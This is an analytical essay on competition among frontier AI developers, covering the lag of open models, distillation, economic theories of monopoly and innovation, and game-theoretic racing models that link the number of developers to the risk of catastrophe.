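*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models trail the frontier by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret and by 4 to 6 months on public tests. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more useful. So the true gap may be closer to 8 to 10 months.

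Still, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now a serious competitor. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that at its launch in October it scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Its developer, Moonshot, charged half of Opus 5.5's price.

The leading developers keep their customers by frequently releasing better models. Anthropic and OpenAI have a median release cycle of eight weeks, according to Nicolas, so they have usually launched something better by the time an open-weight model catches up with their last one. Interconnects similarly argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and that open models are always trying to catch up. On Epoch AI's measure, a leader that stopped improving its models for four months would lose roughly its whole lead over open-weight models.

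Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which costs much less than discovering how to produce them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column, describes how US security agencies took up the issue and how Anthropic strengthened its defences. Chinese developers then released little of note for two months, which some observers took as proof that they depended on copying. The strong results of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro weaken that argument but don't refute it, since Moonshot could have collected the data earlier.

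Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer a year behind could match the $210 million run for about $35 million, and one four months behind could do so for about $115 million. But leaders use the same improvements to build better models, so cheaper training makes it easier to match last year's frontier than to reach this year's. It also raises concerns about proposed international agreements, which often rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need only small ones.

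### Natural monopoly or fierce competition

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. A year later, their paper *Concentrating Intelligence* described a fiercely competitive market in which prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

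| | September 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The market they saw | GPT-4 clearly ahead, with most sales going to OpenAI | 16 developers past the original GPT-4, with the top four nearly level |
| What they expected | Natural monopoly for the best models, intense competition behind them | Fierce competition, with a tendency towards concentration later |
| Main concern | A monopolist extending its power to products built on its model | Tipping and vertical integration |

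The top-ranked and fourth-ranked models were nearly level. Users preferred the top-ranked one in about 58% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Korinek and Vipra revised their view between the two papers mainly because so many developers had caught up with GPT-4 in a year. The underlying theory, based on economies of scale, hardly changed.

Events since then support parts of both views. The number of developers with competitive models has grown, but two companies now receive 86% of business API spending. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, which is evidence against a natural monopoly, at least one that protects the first company to lead. Sutton's theory offers a third possibility, in which a few developers stay at the top and spend their margins on keeping up with one another.

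The strongest evidence for natural monopoly would be a leader that pulled further ahead with each model generation while rivals left for lack of money. If instead new developers kept reaching the frontier without a rich parent company such as Meta or SpaceX, the market would look contestable. Neither pattern is clear so far. Meta and xAI entered with money from other businesses, while Moonshot and DeepSeek got close to the frontier with much less computing power than American developers have.

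### Leads that reinforce themselves

AI that speeds up AI research could concentrate the market, because a developer with a better model would do research faster, reach the next model sooner and pull further ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that this is the core of the company's business plan and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, experiments also need chips, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. At 1.2 times, a leader would gain at most 2.4 months a year on a rival that got no help from AI. If the leader progressed at 3 times the normal speed and its rival at 2 times, the gap would grow by 12 months of ordinary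 progress every year, and the rival could no longer close it by copying.

As long as developers sell their best models, rivals can share much of the benefit. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most staff at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models through a computing deal. A lead would reinforce itself more strongly if the leading developer kept its best model for its own researchers. That would reduce its revenue from customers for a while, so developers with large reserves or patient investors could do this more easily.

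Estimates of the speed-up may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some developers have begun to publish data that could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how a developer divides its computing between uses.

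OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A growing gap between the two companies' curves would suggest a self-reinforcing lead. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could pull ahead there without any change in the gap.

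## What research on competition and innovation predicts

A leading developer could use its position to pull further ahead, or relax because no rival is close enough to threaten it. Economists have argued since the 1940s about which a company protected from competition is more likely to do, mostly with evidence from manufacturing. The question matters for safety because a developer under less pressure to launch its next model can spend longer testing it.

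### Profits as a source of research money

*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1942) argued that large companies with some protection from rivals were the main source of technical progress. High profits can pay for new investment, and patents, secrecy or long contracts make the investment worth the risk. Schumpeter compared such protection to the brakes on a car, which allow people to drive faster. A few very large profits also attract money to many ventures that fail. He estimated that about half of American corporations in the boom of the 1920s lost money or earned too little to justify the investment. He also cited the Aluminum Company of America, a single seller that cut its price by about 88% between 1890 and 1929 while raising its output from 30 to 103,400 metric tons.

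But Schumpeter thought that new products and methods threaten even a sole seller, and that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks", so he didn't expect a protected company to slow down. If he was right, a dominant developer would have more money for safety work but not much more time for it.

Frontier developers depend less on current profits than this account suggests. Investors have covered OpenAI's large losses, presumably because they hope to own one of the few winners. That fits Schumpeter's argument that the prospect of large profits motivates innovation better than his argument that existing profits fund it.

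### Why a monopolist may gain less from inventing

Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion about monopoly in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared what the same invention would be worth to a monopolist and to an inventor in a competitive industry.

Suppose nobody buys tokens at $16 per million, and each $1 cut in the price sells another 100 trillion tokens a year. If computing costs $4 per million tokens, a monopolist earns the most profit by charging $10, which sells 600 trillion tokens and makes $3.6 billion a year. Then someone finds a method that cuts the computing cost to $2.

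- A monopolist that nobody can challenge would lower its price to $9, sell 700 trillion tokens and make $4.9 billion. The method adds $1.3 billion a year to its profit.
- In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $4 and sales are 1,200 trillion tokens. An inventor can charge the sellers a royalty of up to $2 per million tokens, because above that they would keep using the old method. The inventor earns $2.4 billion a year.

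Arrow proved that the competitive inventor always gains more than the monopolist under these assumptions. This is because much of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making, which economists call the replacement effect.

Arrow's monopolist, however, is unusually well protected from new competitors. He classed a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if other companies could enter with their own inventions. By that definition, frontier AI is closer to his competitive case, even though two companies receive 86% of business API spending.

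His ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make the old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a company that sells both the old and the new product with a company that sells only the new one and competes against the old. In the paper's model, the company selling both has the stronger incentive to innovate if and only if the new product is higher quality. Frontier developers resemble the company selling both, since they often keep selling an older model alongside its successor.

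### Why a threatened monopolist may pay more

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered the case in which a rival could get the invention. In the example, a rival with the $2 method would charge just under $4, take the whole market and earn $2.4 billion a year, while the incumbent, still paying $4 for computing, would earn nothing. The rival would therefore pay up to $2.4 billion a year for the method. The incumbent would pay up to $4.9 billion a year, because it would earn that much with the method and nothing without it. The incumbent outbids the rival because a company with no competition earns more than two competing companies earn together.

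Salant (1982) objected that this result assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. He argued that if companies can trade patents, a rival that is better at research wins the race, and the incumbent never patents merely to keep that rival out.

Jennifer Reinganum raised a different objection. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the conclusion can reverse when nobody knows who will succeed. The rival may fail, and then the incumbent that succeeds has only replaced its own product. A simplified version of her argument uses the same numbers. Let r be the chance that the rival gets the method if the incumbent does not. In billions of dollars a year, the incumbent's gain from getting it is

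4.9 − 3.6 × (1 − r) = 1.3 + 3.6r

The incumbent gains $1.3 billion if r is 0, as in Arrow, and $4.9 billion if r is 1, as in Gilbert and Newbery. The rival gains $2.4 billion whatever r is, so the incumbent has more reason than the rival to invest only if r is above about 31%. If the invention made the old product worthless, either firm would earn the same amount from it, and the incumbent would have less reason to invest at any r below 1. In Reinganum's full model, the incumbent invests less than a challenger and loses the race more often than not.

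Recent AI history is more consistent with her prediction of the winner than with her explanation. OpenAI lost its lead in what businesses spend on APIs to Anthropic, but probably not because it invested less. OpenAI's research and development budget for 2025 was over four times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first nine months of that year.

The predictions of these models also depend on what a successful innovator can stop others from doing. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the field, found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor gets an exclusive right and generally weakens it when others may reach the same result independently, though Gilbert noted important exceptions. No developer has an exclusive right to a level of capability, so the general rule would predict that more competition weakens the incentive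 to improve models. However, closely matched developers are spending heavily, which suggests that frontier AI is one of the exceptions.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the arguments for and against competition in one model. Each industry has two companies that advance one step at a time. For example, a company one step ahead might earn $10 billion while its rival earns nothing. If the two were level, each would earn $5 billion when they avoid competing and nothing when they compete fully.

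When companies are level, full competition doubles the gain from moving ahead, from $5 billion to $10 billion, so they do more research to escape it. For a laggard, full competition cuts the immediate gain from catching up from $5 billion to nothing, so the laggard does less research. It still does some, because catching up is a step towards being ahead.

When competition is weak, companies have little reason to get ahead of each other, so in most industries they are evenly matched, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition can therefore look like an upside-down U.

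Whether the curve turns down as competition increases depends on how easily the laggard can copy the leader. If each step halves costs and copying is impossible, going from no competition between equally advanced companies to full competition lowers the model's overall rate of innovation by 9%. If a laggard catches up by copying alone about once every two periods, the same change raises innovation by 12%. Copying is easy in AI, through distillation and cheaper training, so the model would predict that competition speeds up capabilities. However, the model assumes that when the leader innovates, the laggard immediately learns its previous technology, so the leader never innovates while it is ahead. This fits AI badly, because real developers keep launching AI models while they lead.

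Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average Lerner index, so 1 means perfect competition. Innovation can change competition, for example when a successful company drives out its rivals. To isolate the effect of competition, they used the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the UK's competition authority, and they still found an inverted U.

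The fitted curve for patents peaks at a competition level of about 0.95, equivalent to an average Lerner index of about 0.05. At an index of 0.10, it predicts about 36% fewer patents than at the peak. At the third-quarter Lerner indices of 0.42 to 0.80 estimated earlier for Anthropic, it would predict practically no patents, so the curve isn't informative about markets with such high markups.

The comparison is misleading anyway, because Aghion and colleagues did not observe marginal cost. They used operating profit minus a charge for capital, divided by sales. Anthropic's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 8% of revenue without the donation charge and about −3% with it. Before the charge for capital, the first figure gives a competition score of 0.92, close to the level at which innovation peaks, and the second gives 1.03, beyond perfect competition. Frontier AI therefore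 looks very competitive on this measure if training counts as a running cost, and hardly competitive if it does not.

Later tests have given mixed results. Hashmi (2011), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, used data on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship instead of an inverted U. He could explain both results by assuming that rivals in British industries were closer to each other in technology than rivals in American ones. In laboratory experiments published in 2018, Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz had people play the role of companies. Tougher competition made players who were level invest more and those who were behind invest less, as the model predicts. The evidence for these two reactions is stronger than the evidence that the inverted U holds in every economy.

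### Computer chips and disk drives

Other economists have studied a single industry by estimating how its buyers and sellers make decisions, then simulating a different market structure. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, did this for personal computer processors, a market that Intel shared with the smaller AMD. They found that without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices would have cost buyers $12 billion a year.

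A processor lasts for years, so Intel also competes with the chips it has already sold. Even without a rival, it would have to offer something better to persuade owners to upgrade. AI developers lack this reason to improve because they charge for access to a model by the token or the month, and a monopolist could keep charging for an old one.

Goettler and Gordon also found that competition does speed up innovation under some conditions, such as when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when the market grows fast. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. Closed models get most of the spending even though they cost several times as much as open-weight ones, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

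In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami tested the arguments of Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery, and Reinganum against one another by studying hard disk drive makers' move to a smaller type of drive between 1981 and 1998. Established companies could innovate at lower cost than newcomers and had good reason to move first, but they hesitated because the new drives would take sales from their old ones. This replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers in adopting the new type.

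The same effect seems weaker for AI models. Anthropic earned most of its third-quarter revenue from its newest versions, which shows that it was quick to replace its own products. An old model loses customers to rivals within months anyway, so the developer has little old profit to protect.

### What the theories imply for safety

Nearly all of this research treats faster innovation as a gain. Arrow, for example, concluded that private companies invest too little in invention even under competition. In AI, a more capable model can raise the risk to outsiders, while a better way to test it can lower that risk. Competition can therefore affect safety through how fast capabilities improve, how much safety research is done and how much care developers take before release.

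The table applies each theory to these outcomes, although none of the economists discussed AI safety. It shows the expected effect of weaker competition.

| Theory | Speed of capability | Safety research | Care before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumpeter | Faster | More money available | Slightly more, because new products remain a threat |
| Arrow: secure monopolist | Slower | Less that customers would pay for, more that benefits the whole industry | More, because waiting is cheap |
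| Gilbert and Newbery: leader that a rival could replace | Faster | Less, if staying ahead takes the same staff and chips | Less, because waiting could cost the whole market |
| Aghion and colleagues: level companies | Slower | More, if staff and chips move from capability work | More |

The second column combines two effects. Higher profits can fund more research of every kind, but a bigger reward for being ahead shifts researchers and chips towards capability research. Total research could therefore rise while safety research falls, and a study that measured innovation by counting patents would show an improvement.

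Arrow's account of why companies underinvest in research fits safety research especially well. Once an inventor's results become known, others can use them without paying, and he expected this problem to be worst for basic research. A monopolist would count the benefits that a developer with rivals ignores because they go to those rivals. Arrow thought that capturing more of an invention's value was the only reason to expect a monopolist to invent more, and this reason is stronger for safety methods that everyone can copy than for capabilities that a developer sells. He also argued that governments and non-profit institutions should pay for research that companies neglect, which wouldn't require a concentrated market.

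The formula in the token example gives the cost of delaying release for testing. If testing delays the new method by a year, a secure monopolist loses $1.3 billion. If there is a 50% chance that a rival uses the method during that year, the expected loss is $3.1 billion. A leader's willingness to test therefore depends on how likely a rival is to overtake it during the test, which market shares predict poorly. A two-week test might cost a developer with a three-month lead very little, even in a market with many sellers.

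### Races for priority in science

Studies of innovation races rarely measure how carefully the work was done, because inventions are hard to grade. Research on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins offers an unusually good test. Scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which includes standard measures of quality, such as how well a proposed shape matches the experimental data. As Clancy explains, the records also include when a team took its sample to be X-rayed, so researchers can see which teams were working on the same protein.

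Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to study the race to publish first. In their model, a scientist who works longer on a project gets a better result but runs a greater risk that a rival publishes before her. Suppose another month would make the result 5% more valuable, and she would lose 60% of the credit if a rival published first. If the chance of losing the race that month is 10%, she loses 6% of the value on average by waiting, so she publishes now. If the chance is 5%, she loses only 3% by waiting, so she keeps working.

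The model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most rivals and are therefore the most rushed. In the data, structures that looked more important beforehand did draw more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

The tendency for more important proteins to have lower-quality structures was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. This suggests that racing to publish caused at least part of the pattern, though important proteins might also be harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

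The parallel with AI is worrying because the most capable models are the most valuable to launch and may also be the most dangerous. If developers respond like these scientists, they would test those models least thoroughly. But a developer that launches second can still win customers within months, so it may lose less than a scientist who publishes second. Rushing could do more harm in AI, though, because an accident with a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, whereas another team can redo a poor protein structure.

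The size of the reward for being first also affects how long companies wait. Hopenhayn and Squintani studied when companies choose to patent an invention and found that weaker patent rights could raise welfare by 46%. Weaker rights reduce competition, so companies spend longer developing an idea before they patent it. In AI, buyers who switch suppliers easily may similarly weaken the race to launch first, because they make an early launch less valuable.

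## Racing models and the number of developers

In a patent race, the worst result for a company is losing to a rival. An AI race may end worse, because the winner's system could cause a disaster that leaves every competitor with nothing. Since 2013, researchers have built models of such races to work out how much safety each developer would give up for speed, and how that changes with the number of developers. They solve most of these models for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

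### A race in which the highest score wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

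A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by 0.01.

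- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e.
- It takes an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n.

The team stops cutting safety when se/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ / (en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Another rival leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but makes the cost smaller, so safety falls as n rises. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

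If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level s = c / (en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1. Suppose Δ = 0.3 and e = 1. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's, and it gets nothing from losing, so it will go that low as long as its safety stays above zero. The leader can therefore be sure of winning only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

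The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas for µ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, having more teams is more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's average margin over the runner-up. That margin is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2, it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

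Halving the enmity lowers the risk whenever the risk is above zero. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, showed that sharing the prize has the same effect. If all the companies promise in advance to donate half of the winner's profits to causes they value as much as the profits, the effective enmity halves. If they value the donations less, the enmity falls by less.

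Adding teams does not always raise the risk. When nobody's capability is known, the risk stays at zero until n exceeds µ/e, so with µ = 4 and e = 0.5 it is zero with up to eight teams. Adding teams can even lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With the same µ and e, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team seldom wins among five. But this reversal happens only when the race is already fairly safe. With e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. If the same teams knew one another's capabilities, going from two to five at µ = 4 would raise the risk from 12% to 27%.

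Armstrong and colleagues concluded that risk is lowest when no team knows how strong any team is. Later studies mostly contradict this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that a 2022 study found that making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so none can see a rival slow down and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies develop their technology over time and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. Frontier developers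 release AI systems every few weeks and watch one another closely, so a model with repeated choices probably describes them better.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

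For example, suppose the industry has 120,000 chips. Two companies with 60,000 each might use 20,000 each for speed and the rest for safety. Four companies with 30,000 each might still think they need 20,000 each for speed. The number of chips used for speed would double from 40,000 to 80,000, and the number used for safety would halve.

The model has a critical number of companies. Below it, each company expects to gain if somebody reaches AGI. Above it, each expects to lose, but they all keep racing. An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can happen. Say that the first company to reach AGI earns $100 billion, N equal companies have the same chance of being first, and a catastrophe would cost every company $60 billion whether or not it took part. The chance of catastrophe is 5% for each company in the race. When somebody reaches AGI, each company can expect,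 in billions of dollars,

(1 − 0.05N) × 100/N − 0.05N × 60

Each company's expected payoff is $39 billion with two companies, $8 billion with four, zero with five and −$6.3 billion with six. All six companies would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But if one left, the other five would still run a 25% risk of catastrophe, and the company that left would lose $15 billion on average with no chance of the prize, so it stays in the race.

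Dziuda, who teaches at the policy school UChicago Harris, gives the same explanation in the school's account of the paper (2026). A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it was in the market, so the company may as well try to win. This could help explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the risks while spending billions on development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It calls the range in which companies race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

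The cut-off depends on the stakes. If a catastrophe cost each company $30 billion instead of $60 billion in the example, six companies would still expect a gain but seven would not. Companies that cared less about catastrophe would therefore be less likely to race against their own interests, though the public would be no safer.

Consolidation can improve welfare in some versions of the model. Giving every company more chips always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because companies can pursue both safety and speed. Limits on computing power might therefore increase risk in a concentrated market, even if they reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with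 support for those that remain.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) separates the reasons for racing and quantifies each. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

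Danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster could strike. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main scenario, H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

Delay lowers H by giving safety research more time, so developers know more when they reach each level of capability, but raises it by keeping them exposed to risk for longer along the way. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month the value of a month, V. When developers put half of their computing into capability research, V is 0.083, so a one-month delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

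In Gan's model, a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

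Gan derives the condition for slowing down by comparing the cost and the gain when one of N equal developers arrives a month sooner.

1. The developer's own models carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by speeding up alone it raises H by only V/N. This proportional loss in its chance of surviving is the cost.
2. Its payoff comes a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. Its chance of winning the prize also rises, by κ(N − 1)/N². Measured against the Π/N + B it can expect to receive, the better odds are worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
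3. The developer has no reason to change its speed when the cost equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right side is the hurdle, the smallest cut in the hazard for which a racing developer accepts another month of delay. If a common rule delayed all developers by a month, their odds of winning would not change and they would count the whole of V, so the hurdle would be just r.

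Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and Π at three times B. With three developers, π is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%. The table shows the same calculation for two and four developers, along with its implications.

| Developers | Nr | Contest, κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, % a month | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
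| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three developers to two reduces the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three reduces it by 69. A single developer would behave the same way as an industry under a common rule, because the hurdle falls to r when N = 1. If the common rule could delay the industry by no more than a year, the best rule would use 7.7% of computing for capability research and leave a 47% risk.

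The common rule maximizes the developers' joint profit. It leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause to everyone else, which would justify going slower, and the benefits customers would get from better models, which would justify going faster.

### How much of the race is about the prize

The racing hurdle is 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. The hazard externality, which here covers only harm to rival developers, adds 0.50 percentage points. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, about 94% of the difference.

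That percentage is partly a result of how Gan calibrated the model. Gan assumed that three racing developers spend half of their computing on capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. Impatience and the hazard externality account for a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the rest had to come from the contest.

Comparing probabilities of catastrophe gives a less one-sided answer, but it depends on which force is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, and removing the hazard externality as well would lower it to 6%. The contest would then account for 91% of the total reduction. If the externality were removed first, so that each developer counted all of the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only 39% of the total reduction.

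The contest to win and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates treats every gain from speed, including better odds of winning, as if it were three times as large. The race is far slower when either force is missing. Developers would use 0.33% of their computing for capability research without the contest and 3.1% without the hazard externality, compared with 50% when both operate.

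The contest explains 65% of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains more. So if catastrophe is less likely, the prize matters less as a cause of racing and each developer's small share of the danger matters more.

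### One developer's restraint and open publication

A cautious developer could slow down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cut its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as if the same rule bound all three. If the developer cut to 5% or 10% instead, the reduction would be 28% or 30% as large as under a common rule at that level.

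Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. When one developer slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but it also gains more from a small further lead, which is a reason to speed up. If the first developer slows down only slightly, its rivals slow down too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). This is always true with two developers. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Restraint by one developer is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more developers.

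Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model competitors should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down as well. Their result depends on the company convincing its rivals, which is difficult when slowing down means losing its lead. Gan's example shows that restraint can help a little even if rivals don't slow down, because one fewer developer is adding to the danger at full speed.

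The model also has an alternative to a common rule, which is for every developer to publish all its capability findings immediately. They would then all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also raise everybody's hazard and speed up everybody's arrival in the same proportion, so each developer would weigh the full danger against its own impatience. The equilibrium condition becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule.

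Gan notes that real publication would fall short of the model's ideal, because a delay gives the publisher a head start, companies keep some research to themselves and findings reach foreign rivals. Today's open-weight releases are also far from that ideal. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish finished models, but the American leaders keep their methods private, so the race continues. The catastrophe in the model is developers losing control of AI. It leaves out the risk that criminals use a published AI model to make a weapon, which would be the main objection to publishing everything.

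### How far to trust the numbers

The figures of 18 and 69 months describe a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share and the relative size of the prize. The paper does not measure any of these inputs for an actual company.

The racing results are very sensitive to the model's inputs. If a lead were half as decisive, three developers would use 8% of their computing for capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 49%. If a lead were twice as decisive, that share would reach its 95% limit. The most important unknown is therefore how much a few months' lead is worth. Market evidence suggests that a lead has not kept its value for long, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business sales within about two years. But the prize in the model goes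 to whoever leads when AI surpasses human scientists, and that lead could be much harder to reverse.

The calculation fails if full-speed development has less than about a 12% chance of ending in catastrophe. No value of κ then produces a 50% research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push the share higher. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than ones that do. The calculation also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because a rapid race concentrates so much danger in each month that slowing down exposes developers to much more of it.

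The effect of adding developers depends on an assumption about hazard. In the main version, four developers moving at a given speed are no more dangerous than three, since each carries a smaller share of the same total. An alternative version gives each developer a fixed hazard of its own, so that a newcomer adds danger. The condition is then

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The hurdle is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each developer races slightly less hard because the prize is split among more contenders. In Gan's numerical calculations, total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, since more developers could cause a disaster, but Gan did not prove this in general.

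The effect of a new developer also depends on where it gets its chips. In Gan's model, every developer has its own supply, so an entrant adds to the industry's total. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers divide a fixed total. This seems closer to the market of 2026, in which chips are scarce and SpaceX, which owns one developer, rents computing power to another. If a developer closed, its rivals would probably take over its chips, and the industry would lose a competitor without slowing much.

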